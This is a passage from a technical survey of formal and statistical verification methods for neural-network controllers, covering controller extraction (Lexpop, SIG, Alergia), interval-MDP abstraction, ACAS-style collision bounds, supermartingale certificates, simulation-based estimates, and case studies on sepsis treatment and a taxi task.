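Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify recurrent controllers together with their environment. Each step of a run is a pair of an environment state and a hidden state. They assume that the network and the environment are both piecewise linear. Verification is then decidable for LTL formulas that concern a fixed number of steps, but undecidable in general for other LTL formulas.

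For formulas without a deadline, Hosseini and colleagues combine unrolling and invariants with a search for "lassos", runs that return to an earlier pair and can therefore repeat the same loop forever. A lasso gives a finite description of an infinite run. The method can miss infinite runs that never repeat exactly, such as the robot's endless trips between Start and Ledge with threshold 0.7. To keep the calculations manageable, they first compute a range for every number in the network at every step. This is fast, but the ranges are often too wide, so an exact solver then checks the cases that the ranges leave undecided. On tasks from standard reinforcement learning libraries, this approach was faster than earlier methods in every case they compared, by up to a factor of ten.

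Some verifiers model the environment as a set of possible next states without probabilities. They can show only whether a crash is possible. In the ledge example, such a verifier would reject every policy that ever sets off, because both "back" and "push" can end in a crash. It could not distinguish a crash probability of 0.0247 from one of 0.08, even though only the first meets the requirement.

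### Extracting a finite-state controller

Another approach is to replace the network with a finite-state controller that imitates it and then verify the controller. Carr and colleagues did this in 2020 by adapting the "quantized bottleneck" of Koul, Fern and Greydanus. They inserted a small network that compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, so there are at most 3ᴮ memory states (27 when B is 3).

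Next they simulate the modified network in the model. At every step they record the current memory, the action, the new observation and the next memory. The memories from these runs become the controller's nodes, and the recorded changes become its update table. They fill in the actions by querying the network for its action probabilities at each node and observation. PRISM then analyses the chain of states and nodes.

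A controller may fail the requirement because it has too little memory or because its network is badly trained. To distinguish these causes, Carr and colleagues take the pairs that the model checker identifies as critical to the failure and compute the entropy of the controller's action choice there, −Σ μ(a) log μ(a), where μ(a) is the probability of action a. With the logarithm taken to the base of the number of actions, the entropy runs from 0, when one action is certain, to 1, when all are equally likely. High entropy suggests that the network has rarely seen these situations, so the procedure trains it further on runs that start from the critical states. Low entropy means that the controller strongly favors a wrong action, perhaps because it cannot distinguish two situations, so the procedure gives it more memory. In their example with three "blue" states, the one-node controller always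 chooses "up" and has entropy 0, so the procedure adds the second node that the task needs.

Carr and colleagues ran ten rounds of retraining on each benchmark. On the largest, a navigation task with 160,000 states, a controller with 9 memory nodes reached its target without hitting an obstacle with probability 0.98. PRISM's solver for partially observable models ran out of memory on a version with 625 states. On a maze with 23 states, the controller's expected cost was 13.29, about 10% above the 12.04 achieved by an existing solver, so their description of the controllers as within 2% of the optimum does not fit all their results.

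### Lexpop

Carr and colleagues trained their network on examples from policies that see the full state. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead use reinforcement learning, which lets them handle larger models. Their system, Lexpop, trains a recurrent network with a hidden layer of 32 memory units. Training takes about 23 minutes and uses 256 parallel copies of a fast simulator generated from the formal model.

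Lexpop then records about a million steps of the trained policy and extracts a controller from the observations and actions alone, without looking inside the network. It can do so in two ways:

- **Alergia**, an existing algorithm, arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches whose continuations are statistically indistinguishable. If the network is equivalent to some finite-state controller, Alergia finds it in the limit of unlimited data. The data determine the number of nodes.
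- **SIG**, a new method, trains a second network to predict the recorded actions when its only memory is one of N nodes. The engineer chooses N. Choosing a node is a jump, which ordinary training cannot handle, so during training the memory is a blend of nodes that gradually sharpens into a single one. Afterwards, querying the second network for every node and observation gives the controller's table.

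Both the action and the next memory node can be random. If α gives the action probabilities, δ the node probabilities and z is the observation in state s, a SIG controller moves from (s, n) to (s′, n′) with probability

δ(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ α(a | n, z) · Tr(s, a, s′).

Storm computes the controller's value from this chain. For the recurrent network itself, Hudák and colleagues can only estimate the value by simulation.

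The table compares Lexpop with SAYNT, a leading solver that searches for a controller directly in the model. SAYNT had 30 minutes. The first three rows show the probability of reaching a target and the others show an expected total reward, so higher is better in every row. Lexpop's figures are averages over the middle half of ten runs.

| Model | States | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Alergia controller | SIG controller |
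|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |

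Lexpop's controllers clearly beat SAYNT's on the five models with more than 15,000 states, lose on rocks-16 and roughly match them on maze-10. On the large models, SAYNT relied mainly on a memoryless policy that it found at the start and could not improve in the time available. On rocks-16, the recurrent network was already worse than SAYNT's controller, so little of that loss comes from extracting a controller from the network.

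The SIG controllers have only three nodes, the maximum Hudák and colleagues allowed for these models. For the drone model, this gives at most about 1.56 million pairs, which Storm can handle. Alergia's controllers have between 4 and 20 nodes, and verification with them took up to six times as long. The three-node controllers nearly match a network with 32 real-valued memory units, which suggests that these tasks need little memory, or at least that the networks used little of theirs.

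Some tasks need a controller with more memory. Hudák and colleagues also trained policies for families of models, judging each policy by its value in the worst member of the family. After each round of training, a model checker finds the member in which the current controller does worst and adds it to the training set. In a family of 3,200 drone models, the extracted controllers reached the target with an average worst-case probability of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for an earlier method. In a family of 7,056 models called avoid-large, however, the controllers fell further behind the network as training went on. When Hudák and colleagues removed the restriction to finitely many nodes from the imitating network, it performed as well as the original, so the loss came from the controllers' limited memory of at most ten nodes.

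### Which policy the guarantee covers

Storm and PRISM analyse the extracted controller without running the recurrent network, so what they prove about the controller may not hold for the network. In the drone model, the controllers reach the target with probability 0.58, while the network's estimated probability is 0.61. If the requirement were at least 0.6, the controllers would fail it, but that would not show that the network fails. Likewise, the network may exceed a crash limit that a controller meets.

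Both limited memory and limited data contribute to the difference. The ledge robot with threshold 0.66 reaches its fourth visit to Ledge only about once in 857 runs, so there is a 56% chance that it never pushes in a sample of 500 runs. A controller extracted from such a sample would always go back, and its crash probability would be 0.0244 instead of 0.0247. Lexpop adds another difference, because its simulator replaces unavailable actions with random ones during training, but Hudák and colleagues remove those actions from the policy for extraction. They say this slightly affected its performance.

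The robot's error is small because few runs ever reach a point where the controller and the network choose differently. Until they reach such a point, runs have the same probabilities under both policies. In general, if both policies are deterministic, their crash probabilities can differ by at most the probability that a run ever reaches a disagreement, here about 0.0012. With an upper bound on that probability, the controller's guarantee would also apply to the network, with the bound as a margin of error. Similar average values, such as those in the table, do not provide such a bound, because two policies can succeed equally often but fail in different situations. In a task without a deadline, even a small chance of disagreement at each step can add up to near certainty, which makes the margin useless.

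The simplest solution is to deploy the extracted controller and discard the network. Carr et al. and Hudák et al. both treat the controller as the final product and use the recurrent network only to find a good policy. The guarantee then covers the policy that runs, though this policy may perform worse than the network it was extracted from.

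## Bounds and estimates when the chain cannot be built

The state of CartPole consists of four real numbers, which are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. If a run starts from one known state and each step has finitely many outcomes, the policy can reach only finitely many states before a deadline, so a program can build the chain. If the starting position can lie anywhere within a range, the program never finishes because there are infinitely many starting states. A finite chain can also be too large for the computer's memory, as in the collision model on the 12 × 12 grid.

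Without the chain, a verifier can still compute a sound bound, a number that the true probability provably does not exceed. It can also simulate the policy and report a statistical estimate, which an unlucky sample can make wrong. The table compares these results with the value on the whole chain, for the ledge robot that chooses "short" and "back":

| Result | Crash probability | Possible error, if the model is right |
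|---|---|---|
| Value on the whole chain | 1/41, or about 0.0244 | Numerical error only |
| Sound bound | At most 0.04 | None, but the true value may be much lower |
| Statistical estimate | 0.0244 ± 0.01, with 95% confidence | An unlucky sample, in at most 1 case in 20 |

Any of these results would show that the robot meets its limit of 0.05, although the estimate shows it only with 95% confidence. An upper bound of 0.06 would not settle whether the robot meets the limit, because the true probability could be above or below 0.05.

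### Grouping states into regions

Suppose the ledge is a metre wide and the state records exactly where on it the robot stands. Ledge is then a set of infinitely many states. Going back and pushing have the same outcomes everywhere, but the network takes the position as an input, so its probability of pushing varies from place to place. An abstraction treats the whole ledge as one region and uses ranges that cover every position in it. The general procedure is:

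1. Divide the state space into finitely many regions, such as boxes.
2. For each region, find a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each action.
3. For each region and action, find the regions in which the next state can lie.
4. Combine the results into an interval MDP, which is an MDP with a range for each transition probability instead of a single number.
5. Compute the highest crash probability that these ranges allow.
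6. If this is above the limit, split some of the regions and repeat.

The quickest way to bound a network's output over a region is to pass ranges through it layer by layer, which is a form of abstract interpretation. If a neuron computes 2a − b and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, its output lies between −1 and 2. This range is valid but can be too wide. For instance, if a and b are equal in every state, the output lies between 0 and 1.

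Mixed-integer linear programming is slower but finds the exact range of each score. A ReLU neuron outputs either 0 or its input, and a binary variable can record which. Once all these variables are fixed, the network is a linear function. The solver searches over their values for the highest score of any state in the region.

A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that over the whole ledge the score for "push" lies between 0.15 and 0.50, and the score for "back" between 0.70 and 1.00. The probability of pushing is highest when "push" has its highest score and "back" its lowest, which gives 1/(1 + e^0.2), or about 0.45. The opposite extremes give the lowest probability, about 0.30. These bounds may be loose, because "push" may have its highest score at one end of the ledge and "back" its lowest at the other.

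If the robot always chooses "short" at Start and pushes with probability q at Ledge, it crashes with probability

x = (0.02 + 0.06q) / (0.82 + 0.18q),

which rises with q. When q can vary between 0.30 and 0.45, the crash probability therefore lies between 0.0435 and 0.0522. In larger models, a method called robust value iteration finds the worst case. It works like ordinary value iteration, except that in each round it uses the most harmful probabilities that the ranges allow.

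The limit of 0.05 lies between these bounds, so the result is inconclusive. The verifier can cut the ledge in two and bound the scores again on each half. If the probability of pushing is between 0.30 and 0.40 on both halves, the robot crashes with probability at most 0.0493, which proves that it meets the requirement. The policy is the same, but the earlier bounds included values between 0.40 and 0.45 because they combined scores that never occur together.

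Splitting the ledge can help even if the robot really does push with probability 0.45 on one half and 0.30 on the other. If the robot is equally likely to land on either half in the model, the crash probability is 0.0479. Without the split, the verifier has to assume the robot always lands on the more dangerous half.

### What ranges lose

The calculation above put a range on the robot's choice of action and kept the known outcome probabilities for each action. If the verifier instead puts a separate range on the probability of each next state, the ranges no longer fully capture how those probabilities depend on each other. When the robot pushes with probability between 0.30 and 0.40, it moves from Ledge to Crash with probability 0.19 to 0.22, to Start with 0.54 to 0.63 and to Goal with 0.18 to 0.24. The worst combination within these ranges is 0.22, 0.60 and 0.18, which no value of q produces.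 It raises the bound from 0.0493 to exactly 0.05, which leaves no margin.

The loss can be larger when regions are small compared with the distance a system moves in one step. Suppose a robot slips left or right with probability 0.5 each. On the left it lands in region A or B, from which it crashes with probability 0.2, and on the right it lands in C or D, which are safe. The true crash probability is 0.1. An interval MDP only bounds the probability of landing in each region between 0 and 0.5, so its worst case puts half the probability on A and half on B, and the bound is 0.2. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) proposes models that also bound the probability of landing in a cluster of regions, and proves that they give tighter bounds than existing methods for the same division into regions. In this example, knowing that A and B together have probability 0.5 gives the correct value of 0.1.

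Giving each group of states an average behaviour does not guarantee a bound. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that one grouping method, which it calls WA, can give arbitrarily wrong values. In its example, the highest probability of reaching a target is 0.6, but one grouped model gives 0.5 and another gives 1. The paper proves that an interval model gives valid upper and lower bounds.

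If the requirement has no deadline, a probability range that starts at exactly 0 can change the result. A robot at Start that chooses "short" with a probability of at least 0.001 and otherwise waits will eventually leave with probability 1. If the lower bound is 0, the worst case is a robot that never leaves. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when no range starts at 0, verification reduces to the analysis of an ordinary MDP. Otherwise, it becomes more like a game against an opponent and requires a more restricted kind of monitor for the temporal formula. Softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly 0, so a policy that samples from it avoids the problem if the computed lower bounds are also above 0.

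### Bounds for simulated controllers

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) uses abstraction to check networks that balance a pendulum or the pole in CartPole. Each network has three layers of 64 neurons and always takes its top-scoring action. The only randomness comes from a fault that, with probability 0.2, makes the controller carry out an action twice.

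The program MOSAIC first divides each box of states into smaller boxes in which the network always takes the same action. It adds a layer to the network whose output is negative when the network chooses a given action and positive when it doesn't. If the bounds on that output are both negative, the network chooses the action everywhere in the box, and if both are positive, it chooses it nowhere in the box. Otherwise the program halves the box along its longest side and checks each half.

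Each settled box becomes one choice in an ordinary MDP. PRISM then computes the highest failure probability over all choices, as if an opponent could pick the worst part of each region at every step. The program splits the starting regions with high bounds and repeats the analysis. For the pendulum, with a horizon of only seven steps, 50 rounds of splitting found new starting regions with a failure bound of 0. The MDP grew from about 160,000 to 225,000 states, and the computation took roughly 50 minutes.

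A policy that samples its actions can assign them slightly different probabilities in every state, so a region may have no part where those probabilities are constant. Bacci and Parker (2022) therefore switched to interval MDPs in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They bound each action's score with mixed-integer programming and split a region until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen amount, the spread. To decide where to cut, they sample the network at 1,000 points in the region and look for the line that best separates high probabilities from low ones.

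The experiments tested three controllers with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. In the first task, a paddle must keep a ball bouncing; in the second, a car must not overtake the one ahead; and in the third, a pendulum must stay upright. The environments themselves were deterministic. The table shows some of the results. "Merging" means reusing an earlier region when a new one lies inside it, to save time.

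| Task | Steps | Shape of regions | Spread | Merging | Regions | Failure bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 6,273 | 0.0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car | 7 | Rectangles | 0.33 | Yes | 10,702 | 0.084 | 85 |
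| Car | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

The first three rows concern the same task. The ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 comes entirely from the abstraction. Rectangles that were too large contained most of the states the controller visits and also overlapped with the unsafe ones. Octagons can follow slanted boundaries, so they include less extra space. An engineer can therefore conclude little about a policy from a high bound before trying other settings.

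The horizons in the table are mostly the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. Building the abstraction took most of that time. The errors also grow with each step, because each step encloses the possible next states in a region that is slightly too large, and the following step starts from that region. Marzari and colleagues describe the same growth in verifiers that compute sets of reachable states without probabilities.

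These methods also depend on the network's architecture. Marzari and colleagues point out that Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, violate the piecewise-linear assumption that many of the tools rely on.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) has the longest horizon of the studies here. It checks networks that advise a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing when another aircraft approaches. The networks are loosely based on ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that looks up its advice in a large table. In earlier work, replacing the table with networks cut the storage needed by a factor of 1,000. This study uses one network for each possible previous piece of advice, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons.

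The state contains the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. A near mid-air collision occurs if they are then also within 100 feet vertically. The model advances in one-second steps. In the model, the pilot reacts a second late and, after an instruction to climb or descend, accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

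Katz and colleagues divide the states into boxes called cells and use ReluVal, a network verification tool, to list every piece of advice that the network could give within each cell. If several are possible, they assume the worst one. For the ledge robot, if the network pushes anywhere on the ledge, the verifier would assume that it pushes everywhere on the ledge, and the crash bound would be 0.08.

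They make a similar assumption about movement. An acceleration that has a given probability can carry different states of one cell into several different cells, and the verifier assigns the whole probability to the most dangerous of them. The bound for a cell c is then

p(c) = max over possible actions a of Σᵢ pᵢ · (highest bound among the cells that outcome i can lead to),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i under action a. Value iteration solves these equations.

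To reduce the errors, the program splits cells in two stages. Before value iteration, it splits cells in which the network can give more than one piece of advice. It first evaluates the network at the corners of a cell, and if the advice differs between corners, it splits the cell without running the slower verification tool. This cut the time for the full model to 656 seconds, compared with 2,500 seconds for splitting along every dimension and an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid.

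During value iteration, the program also splits a cell if one outcome can lead to cells with very different bounds. A threshold sets how large the difference has to be. The effect was dramatic in a simplified version in which the other aircraft descends at a constant 90 feet per second:

| Which cells the program splits | Cells | Time | Highest collision bound at 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with several possible actions | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
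| Also those with next-cell differences above 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Also those with next-cell differences above 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Also those with next-cell differences above 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| The same, and those whose possible actions differ in risk by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

The bounds in the first two rows are correct but useless, since every probability is at most 1. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million of them.

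For the full model, the program ran for about ten days on nine processor cores and proved that the probability of a near mid-air collision is at most 0.0605 from every state with 40 seconds left. In the worst case, both aircraft were descending fast and the other aircraft was about 660 feet below. If both begin in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. The model exaggerates pilot errors and the bounds cover the worst starting states, so neither figure is a prediction of how often aircraft would collide in service.

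Katz and colleagues compared the bounds with 1,000 simulated encounters from each of several starting points. The bounds were higher than the simulated values, as upper bounds should be, but followed them closely. They conclude that the method suits controllers with few inputs, since the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. This growth makes the method infeasible for a network that takes camera images.

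### Training a network to suit the abstraction

Much of the work so far is finding out what a network does across a whole region. Training a network that cannot distinguish the states within a region avoids this. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) divided the continuous states of four classic control tasks into finitely many abstract states and trained on those. It reports that the resulting controllers performed comparably to ones trained on the original states.

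In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to policies that sample their actions. They call the regions decision units. If a unit covers pole angles from 0.01 to 0.02 radians, for instance, the network gives the same action probabilities at 0.013 and 0.017. A single query therefore gives the exact probabilities for the whole unit, so the verifier does not have to analyze the network's internals or bound its action probabilities. It still has to bound where the system moves next, because different states in a unit lead to different next states.

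Yang and colleagues report tighter bounds over longer horizons than the best existing method, with less computation. The comparison is hard to generalise because, as Marzari and colleagues note, verification over many steps has no standard benchmarks. The approach must also be applied before training, so it can't check a network already trained on the original states. The deployed controller must apply the same division into units.

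### Supermartingale certificates

A certificate can prove a bound without a division into regions. It is a function V that assigns a number to each state and satisfies three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- Outside the unsafe states, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value.

A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. If V meets the conditions, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state.

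The proof treats the run as stopped once it enters an unsafe state. By the third condition, the expected value of V after n steps is then at most V(s₀). By the first two conditions, this expected value is at least the probability of having entered an unsafe state by then, because V is at least 1 for runs that have entered one and at least 0 for the others. The probability of entering an unsafe state within n steps is therefore at most V(s₀). Since this holds for every n, the bound also holds without a deadline.

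For the ledge robot that chooses "short" and "back", let V be 0.04 at Start, 0.2 at Ledge, 0 at Goal and 1 at Crash. The expected next value from Start is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, equal to V(Start). From Ledge it is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.136, less than V(Ledge). The robot never leaves Goal or Crash, so V stays constant there. Since V never increases in expectation, the crash probability from Start is at most V(Start) = 0.04. The smallest valid function gives the exact probability, 1/41. Storm's certificates for upper bounds on finite chains use the same principle.

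A certificate can cover many policies at once. Let V be 0.05 at Start and 0.25 at Ledge. If the robot pushes with probability q, the expected value after Ledge is

0.4q + (1 − q)(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.145 + 0.255q,

which is at most 0.25 as long as q is at most about 0.41. This proves the limit of 0.05 for every robot that never pushes with a higher probability than that. It doesn't matter whether the probability varies with the robot's position or depends on its memory, so the certificate even covers recurrent policies for which this bound on q holds.

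### Neural certificates and how to check them

On a continuous state space, V may have a complicated shape, so a common solution is to train a second neural network to represent it. Training penalises this network wherever a condition fails at a sampled state, which produces a candidate but no proof. A verifier then searches all states for a violation. If it finds one, that state goes into the training data and the process repeats. Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić described such a loop in 2023 as a learner-verifier framework. The policy network can stay fixed throughout.

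*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) lists several ways to check a candidate certificate, including encoding the conditions as a logical formula for a solver and repeatedly splitting the state space until the bounds on each part are tight enough. The paper itself checks a grid of points and relies on Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change.

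Let g(s) be the expected next value of V minus its current value, so that the third condition is g(s) ≤ 0. Suppose g changes by at most K per unit of distance and every state is within distance τ of one of finitely many grid points. If g is at most −Kτ at every grid point, the condition holds at every state.

The number of points can be enormous. If K is 10 and the candidate satisfies the condition with a margin of 0.01, τ must be at most 0.001. A line of length 1 then needs 500 points, and a four-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 needs 500⁴, or about 62 billion. A function that changes more slowly allows a coarser grid, which is a reason to work with the certificate's logarithm. For example, proving a failure probability of at most one in a million can require a certificate to rise from 1 at the start to a million in unsafe states, while its logarithm rises only from 0 to about 14.

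*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning could supply a candidate certificate. Many training methods estimate a value function, the expected discounted reward from each state. The paper proves that, with suitable rewards and some further conditions, subtracting this function from a constant gives a valid certificate that a temporal property holds with probability 1.

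In the ledge example, suppose the robot that chooses "short" and "back" earns 1 per step in Goal or Crash and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value is 10 in both final states, about 8.62 at Start and 7.88 at Ledge. Subtracting these from 10 gives differences of 0, 1.38 and 2.12. After one step, the expected difference is 0.42 from Start and 1.24 from Ledge, so the difference falls by at least 0.8 on average at each step before the run ends. A non-negative quantity cannot keep falling by that much on average forever, so the robot eventually reaches Goal or Crash with probability 1.

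This certificate does not bound the probability of a crash, because it treats Goal and Crash alike. The theorem also assumes that the policy already satisfies the property, so an engineer still has to check the function that training produces. Abate and colleagues confirmed their results on a small grid world, where they could calculate the value function exactly and compare the verdicts with PRISM's. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) and *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) cover certificates for probability bounds.

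*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses sampled runs to construct barrier certificates, which are functions that separate safe states from unsafe ones. Each certificate guarantees, with a stated confidence, that the probability of a run violating the safety constraints is below a certain level. This is a statistical estimate in the sense of the table above, not a proof, because an unlucky sample could produce a false certificate.

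### Estimates from simulation

Simulation needs only a way to run the policy and the model. A program runs the policy n times from the initial state, counts the crashes and divides by n to get an estimate p̂ of the true crash probability p. If the runs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

To keep this chance below δ, set the right-hand side to δ and solve for n, which gives

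n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so the tester needs at least ln(40)/0.0002 runs, which rounds up to 18,445. Halving the error requires four times as many runs. 95% confidence means that the method gives an interval containing the true value in at least 95% of its uses.

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so simulation works as well for CartPole as for the ledge. It works for recurrent policies too, because the program only has to keep track of the hidden state during each run. The ledge robot whose memory never repeats needs the same 18,445 runs as a memoryless one.

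Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for every p. When p is near 0.0244, the estimate from 18,445 runs is within about 0.002 of p 95% of the time, so methods that use the observed crash rate can report a narrower interval. Even these methods need many runs when p is close to the limit. The robot that pushes with probability 0.40 has a crash probability of 0.0493, and reducing Hoeffding's error to the gap between that probability and the limit takes about 4 million runs.

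As noted earlier, it takes about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. After n runs without a crash, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. If the limit is 0.05, 59 runs without a crash are enough.

However, a robot with crash probability 0.0244 has only a 23% chance of completing 59 runs without a crash, so most such tests would be inconclusive. Repeating the test until a batch has no crashes would be wrong, because any policy that can avoid a crash would eventually pass.

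A sequential test lets the tester look at the results after every run without this problem. In Abraham Wald's version, the tester chooses two crash probabilities, say 0.03 and 0.05, and computes how many times more likely the results so far are under one than under the other. The test stops when this ratio reaches a value fixed in advance. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, the robot with crash probability 0.0244 passes after roughly 370 runs on average. The test needs fewer runs because it decides only whether the policy passes. If the policy's crash probability is between 0.03 and 0.05, the test may pass or fail it.

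Statistical model checking applies this kind of sampling to temporal formulas. The program checks whether each run satisfies the path formula, then estimates the probability of satisfaction or tests that probability against a limit. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, used it for neural policies by letting the network make every choice in an MDP. Their example was Racetrack, a grid game in which a car must reach a finish line without hitting a wall, and a slippery road can make an acceleration fail. They mapped the estimated chance of success from each starting cell to show where the policy is weak.

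With many starting cells, some estimates will probably be wrong even if each has 95% confidence. For 95% confidence that all of 100 estimates are within 0.01, each needs a δ of 0.0005 and about 41,500 runs, a little over twice as many as before. On a continuous state space, the states between the tested points remain unchecked, while Katz and colleagues' bound covers every starting state in the range.

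Requirements without a deadline pose another problem, since a simulation has to stop. The robot that chooses "short" and "back" soon reaches Goal or Crash, but a simulation of one that always waits would never end. If the program stops each run after k steps and counts the unfinished ones as safe, it estimates the probability of a crash within k steps, which may be well below the probability of ever crashing.

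### A small chain estimated from runs

Model checking can also follow simulation. Dong, Zhao and Huang, in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, studied a wheeled robot that steers by laser sensors, for which there was no formal model of the environment. They sorted the states of simulated runs by the distance to the nearest obstacle, with one level for negligible risk, three for increasing risk and one for a catastrophic failure. The probability of moving from level i to level j is then

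p̂ᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / Σₖ nᵢₖ,

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times this happened in the runs. PRISM analyses the resulting chain, which can answer many questions from the same data, such as how quickly the robot recovers from a risky situation.

PRISM's result is exact for this chain but only an estimate for the robot. Dong and colleagues did not calculate confidence intervals, but they used enough runs for the results to stabilize, and they cite methods for calculating the intervals.

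Grouping states by risk level also introduces an error that more runs cannot remove. A robot two metres from a wall may be driving towards it or away from it, but the chain treats both cases alike. In the ledge example, suppose the runs follow "short" and "back" and the chain combines Start and Ledge into one level. With unlimited data, the chain gives the correct probability of ever crashing, 1/41, but it also gives a 1.7% chance of crashing on the first step. This is impossible because the robot has to reach the ledge before it can fall.

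## What verification has found in particular controllers

Dennis Gross and his co-authors have applied COOL-MC and its extensions to controllers ranging from treatment plans to language models. All the Markov decision processes are finite and all the policies are memoryless, so Storm could compute each probability on the whole chain. The smallest decision process has fewer than 20 states and the largest has more than 150,000.

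### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. The MDP for the sepsis study comes from ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that Choudhary and colleagues built from about 17,000 patient records in MIMIC-III, an intensive care database. Most states represent a cluster of similar patient conditions, and the network receives 47 numbers that are averages over the cluster. The 25 actions combine five dose levels of intravenous fluids with five of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. An artificial initial state leads to each cluster with the frequency at which patients arrive in it, so each probability refers to a randomly admitted patient.

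Gross first computed what the best and worst possible treatments would achieve in this model:

| Event | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without severe organ dysfunction on the way | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Severe organ dysfunction together with high lactate | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |

"Severe" means a score in the top quarter on SOFA, a standard scale of organ failure. Treatment can change the chance of survival by up to 24 percentage points, but at least 44% of patients develop severe organ dysfunction under any policy. Each bound may come from a different policy, so the policy that is best for survival may not be best in the other rows.

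The trained network reaches the maximum survival probability, but it began by imitating an optimal policy that Storm had already computed. In the 25,000 episodes of reinforcement learning that followed, a safety mechanism called a shield replaced every suboptimal action with a randomly chosen optimal one. The result confirms that the network learned what it was shown, but it is not evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning would find an optimal treatment.

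The policy gives no treatment in 32.4% of the chain's states, and 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving any. About 54% receive the highest dose of fluids without vasopressors at some point, and about 10% receive the highest dose of both.

To find out which inputs the network relies on, Gross used feature pruning, which sets all the weights on one input to zero so the network ignores it, then rebuilds the chain and recomputes the survival probability. The probability dropped most when the pruned input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. A second test shuffled each input's values among the states and measured how much the network's choices changed. The previous fluid dose ranked first in 93.4% of the states.

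Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a rule could fail on patients for whom dose and condition are related differently. It does no visible harm within the model, where the policy matches the maximum to four decimal places. Because the policy reaches all 717 states, an exact match would require an optimal action in every state, and any errors must be too small or too rare to show at that precision.

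Alternatively, the network may be using the average previous dose, which probably differs from cluster to cluster, to identify the cluster and recall a memorised action. That would also be a poor basis for treating new patients, but it would not be a dosing rule. Pruning cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied a network that controlled a taxi and completed two jobs with probability 1. They ranked its inputs by how strongly their activity correlated with that of other neurons. The passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs ranked highest, and pruning these inputs lowered the probability to 0.25. This is what one would expect if the taxi picked one of the four possible destinations at random.

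The result for the first job is harder to interpret. The first passenger always has the same destination, yet removing the destination's x-coordinate together with two other inputs reduced the probability of finishing that job to 0. One of those two was the fuel level, which may account for the whole drop. But a constant input still adds a fixed amount to the neurons it feeds, so removing it can change the network's decisions. A drop after pruning therefore shows that the network depends on an input, but the task itself may not require that information.

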